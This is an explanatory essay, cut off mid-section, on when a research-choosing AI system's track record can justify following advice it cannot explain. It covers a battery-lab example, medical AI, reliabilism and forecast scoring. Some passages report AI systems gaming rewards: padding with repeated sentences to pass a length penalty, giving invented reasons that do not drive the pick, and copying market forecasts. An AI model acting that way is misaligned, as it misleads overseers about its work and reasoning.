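# Trusting research choices nobody can explain, on the strength of a track record

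## What it means to follow research advice nobody can explain

A battery laboratory has money for one of two projects. It could test an additive that slows wear in its present cells, or replace the liquid in those cells with a solid material. The laboratory's experts prefer the additive because it worked in small samples and they understand the chemistry. An AI system recommends the solid, but when the experts ask for a reason, it produces a fluent paragraph that they can neither confirm nor refute. On forty earlier shortlists, the laboratory could afford a short trial of every candidate. The system's choice met the target 26 times and the experts' choice 20 times.

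The case is invented, but laboratories are starting to face versions of it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that doing research, meaning coding and running experiments, "now costs almost nothing in human time". Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and several groups have built AI systems to make that decision too. The question is whether, and under what conditions, a record of success can substitute for an explanation.

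The battery case supplies an example of each term that the question needs.

| Term | Meaning | In the battery case |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser | Whoever or whatever selects which research direction to pursue | The AI system; the expert panel is one too |
| Opaque | Said of a chooser when nobody can state the reasons for its choice in a form people can check | The system ranks the solid first, and nobody can say why |
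| Track record | The list of a chooser's past choices together with how each turned out | Forty picks and their forty trial results |
| Hit rate | The share of a chooser's choices that succeeded by a stated criterion | 26 of 40, or 65% |
| Baseline | The result that the alternative would have had on the same options | The experts' 20 of 40, or 50% |
| Deference | Acting on a choice because of who made it, without an independent case for it | Funding the solid because the system picked it |
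| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of the picks to which the system gave a 70% chance, about 70% succeed |
| Proper scoring rule | A way of scoring probability forecasts under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score | A penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0): a system that believes 70% does best to state 70% |
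| Distribution shift | A difference between the conditions that produced a record and those in which people rely on it | All forty shortlists concerned liquid cells; the new project does not |
| Tail risk | A small chance of a very large loss | The new cell catches fire in a customer's car |
| Proxy outcome | An early measurable result that stands in for the payoff that matters | Wear after 200 charges, in place of ten years on the road |

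### Research directions and research taste

A research direction is a question plus a way of answering it, which a group backs with people, money or computing power for long enough that changing course would set the group back. Funding the solid cell is a choice of direction. Raising the furnace temperature on Tuesday is a much smaller choice, and the difference matters because the group will see the result by Friday.

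Researchers call skill at such choices "research taste". In *Research Taste Exercises*, the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah (2021) defined it roughly as the ability to choose good problems to work on. He explained that it is hard to acquire because a real test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Many of his exercises use faster but less reliable feedback, such as a mentor's rating of each idea from 1 to 10.

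Later definitions of taste are broader. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Its test sets the problem in advance, so it measures only the designing and interpreting. To separate taste from programming skill, the test has the model under evaluation describe its experiments in words, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Anthropic's definition includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. The company says people still have the advantage in taste, "for now".

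Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, went for something they could compute. They define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they define the impact of a paper *p* as the total number of citations one would expect it to collect over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t. A model's judgement is the probability that, given two papers from the same field and period, it picks the one with the larger I. By this definition, a model that usually picks the right paper has good judgement, even if it never gives a reason for its choices.

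### How a system learns to choose without learning to explain

The clearest worked example comes from Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, the tables that rank methods by their score on a standard test. Each training example held a research goal, descriptions of two competing ideas with the results stripped out, and a single digit recording which idea had scored higher. Training then adjusted a small language model so as to shrink one quantity:

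loss = −log P(y | g, A, B)

Here g is the goal, A and B are the ideas, and y is the digit. The loss depends only on how much probability the model puts on the idea that really won, and it falls as that probability rises. If some regularity in the descriptions goes with winning, the model can exploit it without anyone having to name it. The finished model outputs a digit. It found the winner in 77.1% of the test pairs, counting a pair only if the model picked the winner in both orders.

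Mule and colleagues then tried to get the model to give reasons as well. They had it write an argument before its answer, and gave it 3 points for the right pick, minus 3 for the wrong one, and up to 1 for correct layout. They did not reward the quality of the argument. In one version, the model stopped writing arguments partway through training; when the researchers penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences instead. In another, the arguments often shrank to remarks such as that one idea was "more recent", even though the ideas had no dates. Both versions still scored between 71% and 73%. A version first trained on a small set of explanations taken from papers did write coherent arguments, and scored about the same. Its arguments were an improvement, but they don't show whether the model based its picks on them.

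Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, studied fields that have no leaderboards. They trained models on publication records to read a short research pitch and predict which of four tiers the journal that published it belonged to. In management research, models that gave only the tier were right 55% to 59% of the time, while a model that learned to reason step by step before answering was right 40% of the time. Gong and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell: if judgement of quality is largely tacit, forcing it into words loses part of it. One training method in one discipline is thin support for a claim that broad, though neither group needed reasons to get its best score.

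People can't fully explain their own taste either. Gong and colleagues asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort the same kind of pitches into tiers, and found almost no agreement on where each pitch belonged (0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). They did agree roughly on which pitches were better and which were worse. But if they had all been applying criteria they could state, they would presumably have agreed on the tiers more often. The battery laboratory's experts may also be leaving out some of their reasons when they talk about chemistry.

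### Unexplained choices, unexplained systems and checkable results

Someone who objects that nobody can explain an AI system's advice may mean that nobody understands the system, which is different from having no reason for the choice. Large neural networks are poorly understood, yet the output of one might include a reason that people can check, such as that the promising additive samples all came from a single contaminated batch, which anyone could verify in the storeroom. Conversely, a formula that adds up five published weights is about as transparent as a system can be, but if nobody knows why those weights predict success, its higher score for the solid cell stays unexplained. Deference becomes an issue when the choice lacks a reason that people can check, however well they understand the system.

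The model that Tong and colleagues trained writes out its reasoning before it picks a paper, but that reasoning may not explain the pick. In one example, it favoured a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, partly on the ground that methods for generating data go out of date faster. A reader can dispute that reason, but the training reward was 1 for a right pick and 0 for a wrong one, so nothing in the reward tied the pick to the stated reason.

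Checking a prediction afterwards can show whether it was right, but not why the system made it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had a system predict whether unpublished research ideas would beat the existing methods they competed with. Expert researchers then established the true outcomes by building and testing the ideas, at an average of 103.4 hours each. Their work settled 33 comparisons but did not explain any of the system's predictions. A track record depends on such checks, but they come too late to help with the choice being checked. Outside an experiment, they also usually cover only the option that was chosen. Once the laboratory has spent its money on the solid, for example, nobody finds out what the additive would have done.

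### The argument for deference

The battery laboratory is considering deference on a small scale, taking on one project on the recommendation of one chooser. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "deference" for a much larger step, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The paper also allows for deference on individual tasks, which is closer to what the laboratory is considering.

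The case for following the system has four premises:

1. The chooser's record beats the baseline.
2. The next choice is of the same kind as the choices in the record.
3. The score in the record measures what matters.
4. The worst outcome is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to what following the chooser can cost.

If all four premises are true, the laboratory does better on average by following the system on this choice than by following its experts, even though nobody can explain the choice. The premises don't require anyone to know the reasons for it, just as a doctor may prescribe a drug because it worked in trials, before anyone knows how it works. A critic therefore has to reject a premise or show that an explanation provides something the four leave out. Each premise is an empirical claim that the laboratory can test.

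How much it means to beat a baseline depends on the baseline. A hit rate of 65% would be no recommendation if the rule "fund the cheaper project" scored 70%. Jaffe and Sherburn set a demanding baseline by having at least two experts attempt each task and using the best attempt as the standard. Anthropic compared its Claude models with its own researchers at 129 moments in real work sessions, but it chose moments when the researcher had gone off course and warned that the comparison was not like-for-like. In a proper test, both choosers pick from the same options before anyone knows the results, and evaluators then check whether luck could explain the gap.

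It is harder to establish that a new choice is of the same kind as the past ones, because it is rarely obvious in advance which differences matter. A record of forty good picks among liquid cells may not carry over to other kinds of cell. Jaffe and Sherburn's best model outdid their experts on tasks that they designed to give quick feedback and that ended after at most 40 hours of processor time, but a two-year project may require different abilities. Standards also change. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on journals from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on work published after mid-2025, it gave the top grade about 50% too often, which they attributed to standards having risen since the training period. The laboratory can look for past choices that resemble the new one and check whether the hit rate is similar among them.

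Studies have counted quite different things as a "hit." Mule and colleagues count a higher benchmark result, while Tong and colleagues count citations but concede that some influential papers collect few at first. Gong and colleagues describe journal tier as an institutional proxy, not a direct measure of quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether language models anticipate what a research community will go on to study, but according to its appendix, a close match does not by itself imply better research. A chooser could do well on such a test by predicting fashion. Older choices offer a check, because we now know how they turned out and can see whether the early score predicted it.

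The limit on losses is there because a hit rate counts every failure as equal. Suppose a hit is worth V to the laboratory. The system's lead of 15 percentage points is then worth 0.15V per choice. Now suppose that its picks also carry an extra probability q of a disaster costing L, which the experts' picks do not. The advantage becomes

0.15V − qL

and if L is a hundred times V, it vanishes once q passes 0.0015, or about one pick in 670. Forty trials without a disaster cannot rule out a rate that low. Here, though, the laboratory can do more than test the premise. It can go some way towards making it true, by building the first solid cells behind a blast wall and keeping them out of cars until they have survived there.

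## Why a good record might stand in for an explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared medical AI to drugs that work for reasons nobody knows. Some critics wanted hospitals to avoid any system that could not explain its output, even if the alternative was less accurate. London argued that medicine itself often fails to meet that standard.

### Tested results and plausible theories

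London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer designing a bridge knows which loads, materials and site features matter, and can calculate how the bridge will behave within a useful margin of error. The engineer's explanation is good evidence because the theory behind it is nearly complete. In medicine, researchers often don't know how a disease does its damage or how a treatment works, so an explanation may rest on a false theory, but a trial can still show that the treatment helps. London concludes that when little is known about causes, a tested result often has better support than the theory meant to explain it.

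Clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, but why it works is still uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reject London's conclusion but call the comparison with drugs powerful and add penicillin as another example.

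Some treatments had the opposite history, with a convincing theory and bad results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the control group and died at a higher rate, and the organisers stopped the trial early. In both cases, an expert could have given reasons for the treatment that a colleague could follow.

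London also cites figures from drug development, which involves choosing research directions. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large trials that usually come last before approval, fail there. A company normally has a causal explanation for why each drug should work, so a project can have a respectable explanation and still have a 90% chance of failure. The explanation may still be valuable if it raises the chance of success to one in ten from, say, one in a thousand for compounds picked at random. But we would know that only from the success rate of projects with such explanations, which is also a track record.

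Patients in a clinic often differ from those in clinical trials, so doctors adjust for age, other illnesses and much else, often without being able to say how. London thinks this judgement is about as opaque as a neural network and harder to test, since a hospital can run software on thousands of old cases and count the errors. Choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and he wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" without evidence of some benefit that makes up for that risk.

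London attaches conditions to this. Regulators should approve a system for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific illness, and discourage other uses. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and look for the point where its accuracy breaks down. Before hospitals adopt it, a trial should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. After that, someone should keep auditing it as medical practice changes.

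On these terms, the battery laboratory has validated its system for choosing among liquid cells and has not yet validated it for the solid.

### The pneumonia model and patients with asthma

The best-known argument against relying on accuracy alone comes from a pneumonia study that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers had trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. But the network had also learned from the records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the network's predictions to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

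Caruana and colleagues concluded that it was better to give up some accuracy for a model whose workings doctors could read. Doctors could then see the weight on asthma, correct it, and look for similar mistakes, whereas an opaque network might contain others that nobody had thought of. More testing on records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the patients with asthma in those records did die less often.

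London reads the case differently. He separates two quantities that are easy to confuse:

- P(death | patient, usual care), the chance that this patient dies given the treatment such patients normally get
- P(death | patient, no special care), the chance that the patient dies without it

The network correctly estimated the first. A hospital deciding who needs intensive care wants the second, which can't be learned from the records because every patient's outcome partly reflects the care they received. Making the model readable doesn't solve this. Doctors would correct the weight on asthma because they already know that asthma is dangerous, but they would leave alone other weights that reflect past treatment and happen to look plausible. London would have the hospital work out which question its data can answer, test the model on that question, and use it only for that.

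London seems right about where the error lay, but somebody still had to notice it, and in this case they could because a pattern looked strange. His remedy works only if people know enough about how the data arose. The same problem exists in research. Suppose a system learned from the histories of companies that gave their best engineers to their most ambitious projects. It would correctly predict that ambitious projects succeed, and a laboratory that then put two trainees on the solid cell would be disappointed. The laboratory could avoid this without knowing the system's reasons, as long as it knew how those companies had staffed their projects.

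### Reliability as a ground for belief

Philosophers have a more general version of London's view, called reliabilism. Alvin Goldman, who developed it, held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the person who holds it doesn't know how the process works. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. Under its account, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example the paper borrows from Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, which isn't true of a lucky cup from a bad machine.

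Plain reliabilism doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require it, and they list four kinds of support:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation checks its results against measurements.
- **Robustness.** Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individuals and the other whole populations, agreed closely on when it would peak, though one had 5% to 10% more of the population infected.
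- **A history of successes and failures** with the techniques that went into the program.
- **Expert knowledge**, which they consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

Trust in a research chooser has to depend more on its track record than trust in a simulation does. There are usually no equations to verify the chooser against, and validating it means compiling a track record. The laboratory could partly test robustness by asking several systems and seeing whether they agree, but systems that learned from the same published papers may share the same mistakes.

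Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and insists that reliability is a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, and so is more than a track record. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police from people without convictions. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its performance fell to about chance, which suggests that the original score was not an artifact of the method.

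Durán argues that nobody is justified in calling a man a criminal because this network labels him one, however well it scores. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network was given only photographs of faces. But this case does not show that a good record on the right question can mislead, because the score measured agreement with official labels on one collection of photographs, and Wu and Zhang took it to reveal something about criminality in general. People needed to know something about crime, beyond the record, to see the difference.

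In a 2001 paper, Goldman discussed how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can consider the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and biases, and past success, as well as whether other experts agree with them. Goldman thought past success might be the best evidence. He argued that a novice can assess it even without the expertise to judge a claim when it is made, because some claims become easy to check later. Someone who knows no astronomy can't assess the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but can look up on the day and see whether it happens. After enough correct predictions, the novice has reason to believe the astronomer about things the novice still can't check.

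The battery experts are in the novice's position when the AI system recommends the solid. They can't assess its argument, the system has no credentials apart from its results, and the company selling it has a stake in the answer. Its record is the best evidence they have. The results of the forty short trials are as easy to check as a predicted eclipse, because a cell either meets the target or doesn't. Many research choices are harder to check, because their results take years to arrive and only an expert can say whether they count as a success.

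### Where unexplained predictions have done better

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians and a statistical formula predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. The formula nearly always did as well as the clinicians or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined a much larger set of studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas usually equalled or beat the experts, who were clearly ahead in only a small minority of studies. The formulas kept their advantage even over more experienced clinicians.

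Anyone could read these formulas, but their weights came from past cases and needed no causal theory. The reason to prefer them was that they were right more often. Conditions were also favourable, since the outcome was defined and there were plenty of earlier cases of the same kind. Meehl recognised that a person may know something decisive that the formula leaves out. A formula may predict well that a man goes to the cinema on Fridays, but a friend who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. An engineer who has seen the solid material catch fire is in the same position.

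The strongest recent evidence concerns a neural network in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software was a neural network called Transpara, and scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist, while those with high scores went to two.

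The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round. If the software had been sending dangerous scans to a single reader who then missed them, these cancers should have become more common. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

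| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the new method no worse than the standard one if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher. The ratio of the new method's rate to the standard rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed. But the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes rates from 35% lower to 18% higher.

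The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is roughly the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total, which with AI is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the rise comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women that screening found, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, views the extra detections favourably because most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

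MASAI tested a modest kind of deference. A radiologist still looked at every scan and could inspect whatever the software had marked, but the choice of which scans needed only one reader depended on a score whose reasons nobody could check. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. Another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, went further by testing AI reading by itself. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the AI found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met that trial's standard for being no worse.

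### Objections from the way people use advice

Hatherley and colleagues object to putting accuracy first as a general rule in medicine, though they don't want to ban opaque systems. A prediction helps a patient only after a doctor has interpreted it and acted on it, so a less accurate system that doctors understand could do more good than a more accurate one that they don't.

Doctors may refuse to use an opaque system. Psychologists have found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. It is more common among experts in the field, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and where the algorithm seems opaque. Hatherley and colleagues say that even if this is a prejudice, designers have reason to accommodate it, since a system can't save patients if nobody uses it. That is a sound point about design,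 but it isn't evidence that the system is untrustworthy. Likewise, the head of the battery laboratory can't count her own reluctance as a sign that the solid will fail, though she does have to consider whether her staff will work hard on a project they don't believe in.

Some users also want something other than the most accurate answer. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, a pathologist said that the software only had to point out suspicious regions and "doesn't have to be very accurate", because the pathologist would examine them anyway. Such a user may care more about why the software marked a region than about how accurate it is. But this pathologist makes the diagnosis personally and isn't deferring to the software, so the example doesn't affect London's argument about deference.

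The gap between accuracy and results is a more serious problem. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a system may diagnose better than experts in testing and still fail to improve anyone's health, and in 2022 they could point to a lack of evidence that accurate systems had benefited patients. London's conditions already require a trial on patient outcomes. MASAI has since supplied part of the missing evidence, because it tested radiologists and software working together and followed the women to find cancers that screening had missed.

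The evidence is less encouraging for tasks that resemble choosing research. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors working through written cases scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Hatherley and colleagues could say that the model's accuracy did not carry over to the doctors, though a defender of deference could say that the doctors should have copied its answers. GPT-4 gives reasons when asked, so a lack of stated reasons probably wasn't the whole problem. In other studies in the review, people made the opposite mistake and followed the software when it was wrong, and even doctors trained in the limits of AI did this.

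Hatherley and colleagues also question whether opaque models are more accurate. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simpler, readable models can often match neural networks, especially on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and test results. She would keep opaque systems out of high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no readable model does as well. London's argument still holds, because it concerns cases where a readable model would be less accurate. If a readable chooser has an equally good record, the laboratory should use it, since it provides an explanation with no loss of accuracy.

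Nobody knows yet whether such a chooser can exist. Research proposals are mostly free text, which is very different from a table of test results. In experiments by Mule and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues, models that had to write out their reasoning picked winners less accurately, but a written argument is not the kind of readable model that Rudin has in mind. Attaching a second program to explain the first would not help much either. Hatherley and colleagues warn that such explanations only approximate what the system did. The explanations may also describe why the system gave an answer without showing that the answer is a good one, and the battery experts want to know whether the solid is a good bet.

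### Why a chooser is unlike a drug

The comparison with aspirin fails in one important way, because a chooser proposes something new each time. Every patient in an aspirin trial takes the same drug, so each result is evidence about the tablet the next patient will take. But none of the forty earlier trials in the battery laboratory involved the solid cell, so their results are evidence about the system that picked the cell and only indirectly about the cell itself.

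Write pᵢ for the chance that the system's *i*-th pick would succeed. With forty picks, the laboratory can estimate the average:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₀) / 40

The track record gives an estimate of 26/40, or 65%. Because the laboratory tried each pick only once, the record can't show whether every pick had a 65% chance or whether 26 were certain to succeed and 14 were certain to fail. In either case, 65% would be a sensible estimate for the next pick if nothing set it apart. But the laboratory knows that this pick is the system's first solid cell, and the average is little help in judging whether solid cells are likely to succeed.

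Patients differ too, and a drug that helps on average can harm some of them. But researchers can give the same drug to thousands of people and compare the old with the young, so a side effect has many chances to appear. The laboratory has never built a solid cell, so its record could not have revealed a dangerous flaw in one.

The mammography software is a closer parallel to a research chooser, because it also makes a new judgement each time. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that when people and AI systems work together, past performance supports a claim that the process is reliable for a given task but does not directly support any single output. They also assume that the AI system stays the same, whereas a supplier may replace a research chooser with a new version before anyone knows how the first one's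 picks turned out.

In breast screening, a process's record is a good guide to how it will handle the next case. MASAI covered more than 100,000 women, and the next scan is the same kind of image and is read to answer the same question, though even clinical tools have failed after moving to new hospitals. The battery laboratory has only forty cases, and whatever makes a new research direction attractive may also make it unlike the earlier ones.

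The laboratory can make up some of the difference by testing the solid directly. A short trial would produce evidence about the cell itself, so the system's record would have to justify only the cost of that trial. If no cheap trial is possible, as with a project that produces no results until its third year, the laboratory has to commit the money based on the chooser's record.

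## Scoring research choices

If the laboratory has to commit money based on a track record, it matters how people kept that record. The battery laboratory's record is unusually good because it tried every candidate on forty shortlists. Most groups have only a list of the projects they funded and some memories of how promising each one looked at the time.

### Keeping the record

A better record is written before the work starts. An entry might contain the prediction that a cell with additive 12 will keep at least 90% of its capacity after 200 charges, the date the laboratory will judge it (30 June), and the probability the system gives it (70%). The entry also includes the version of the system that made the choice and the candidates it rejected, each with a probability.

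Without a criterion, people can later count a cell that keeps 86% of its capacity as a qualified success. They can also describe a failing project as nearly finished for years if it has no deadline. The probability is useful because a hit rate counts a pick made at 55% the same as one made at 95%.

Leaving choices out of the score can distort it badly. The system missed on 14 of its 40 picks. If the laboratory struck out six of those misses because a furnace broke or a technician left, the hit rate would rise from 65% to 76% (26 of 34). Some exclusions are fair, but they should follow rules written beforehand, and whoever applies the rules shouldn't know how the project turned out. The laboratory should also publish the number of exclusions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), for example, reports that a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus threw out 30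 of its 327 questions.

### Turning probabilities into a score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that works equally well for projects. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then square the gaps and average them over all n forecasts:

BS = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

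Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score uses only r, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. That is p if the project succeeded and 1 − p if it failed:

LS = −[ln r₁ + … + ln rₙ] / n

Lower is better here too. To compare a forecaster with a baseline, divide one Brier score by the other and subtract the result from 1:

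Skill = 1 − BS / BS_ref

BS_ref is the baseline's Brier score on the same projects. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is equal to the baseline, and a negative number is worse than the baseline.

Suppose the system and the experts both give probabilities for five candidates, and the laboratory then tries all five.

| Candidate | Result | System | Squared gap | −ln r | Experts | Squared gap | −ln r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
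| A | Success | 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| B | Success | 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| C | Failure | 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| D | Success | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| E | Failure | 20% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Average | | | 0.148 | 0.453 | | 0.204 | 0.598 |

The system's skill is 1 − 0.148/0.25 = 0.41 against a forecaster who always says 50%, but only 1 − 0.148/0.204 = 0.27 against the experts. A supplier would presumably quote the higher figure.

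The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If the system had given candidate C a 99% chance, its Brier score would have risen to 0.246, about the same as the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Its logarithmic score would have risen to 1.13, much worse than the 0.69 for always saying 50%. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, while the Brier penalty for a single forecast can't exceed 1.

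Both are proper scoring rules. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and this is smallest when q = p. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for rounding up to certainty. Averaging the plain gaps without squaring them looks simpler, but it rewards exaggeration. The same forecaster would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

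A raw Brier score can overstate the skill of a chooser that works on easy projects. If 95% of the projects on a list succeed, anyone who knows that average can forecast 95% every time and score 0.0475, which looks excellent. A good score over a whole shortlist doesn't guarantee good picks either, since a system might be accurate about the hopeless candidates but unable to separate the best two. The laboratory should therefore also track the hit rate, and compare both measures with the same baseline.

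### What forecasting tournaments have found

Psychologists have tested whether people who score well go on scoring well. From 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. After each year, the researchers grouped roughly the top 2% into teams and called them superforecasters. The superforecasters stayed well ahead, though they should have slipped back towards the average if luck had produced most of the first year's ranking. Their new teammates may have helped, so individual skill may not explain all of their lead. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead (described in *Artificial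 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, *Hindustan Times*, 2026).

AI developers now measure their systems against superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which issues new questions every two weeks and scores the forecasts as answers arrive. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the benchmark gives equal weight to questions built from data series, such as share prices, and questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

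The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41. If the system were only as accurate as the superforecasters, a result at least this far from equality in the tested direction would occur about 41% of the time. The test therefore found no clear difference, but it did not show that the two are equally accurate.

Good Judgment disputes the claim, though it has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answer different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

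Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that some language models simply copied the current market forecast when the prompt included it. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions. A research chooser could copy the experts' ratings in the same way. It would score as well as the experts but add nothing, and measuring its skill against theirs would reveal this, because the result would stay near zero.

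The other complaint is that when many systems enter, some may score well by chance. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked ahead of the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table, which covers only data-series questions. By mid-April, three had fallen behind as more answers came in. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster as saying that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". A laboratory that tries out ten choosers and keeps the best has to count all ten when it judges whether the best one's score could be luck.

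Metaculus has a way of dealing with this. In its spring 2026 tournament, it ranked the AI entrants, or bots, on one set of questions and formed the top ten into a team. It then compared that team with ten professional forecasters on 99 other questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts, so the bots couldn't copy them. The comparison uses the logarithmic score, and on a yes-or-no question it is

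100 × ln(r_bots / r_pros)

where each r is the probability that a team gave to what happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages: −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. If every question had been yes-or-no, the first figure would mean that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened, and the last would mean about a quarter of 1% less. The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

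In September 2026, an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. According to the *Hindustan Times* article, the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months. In 2025, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close.

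### Why calibration is weak evidence

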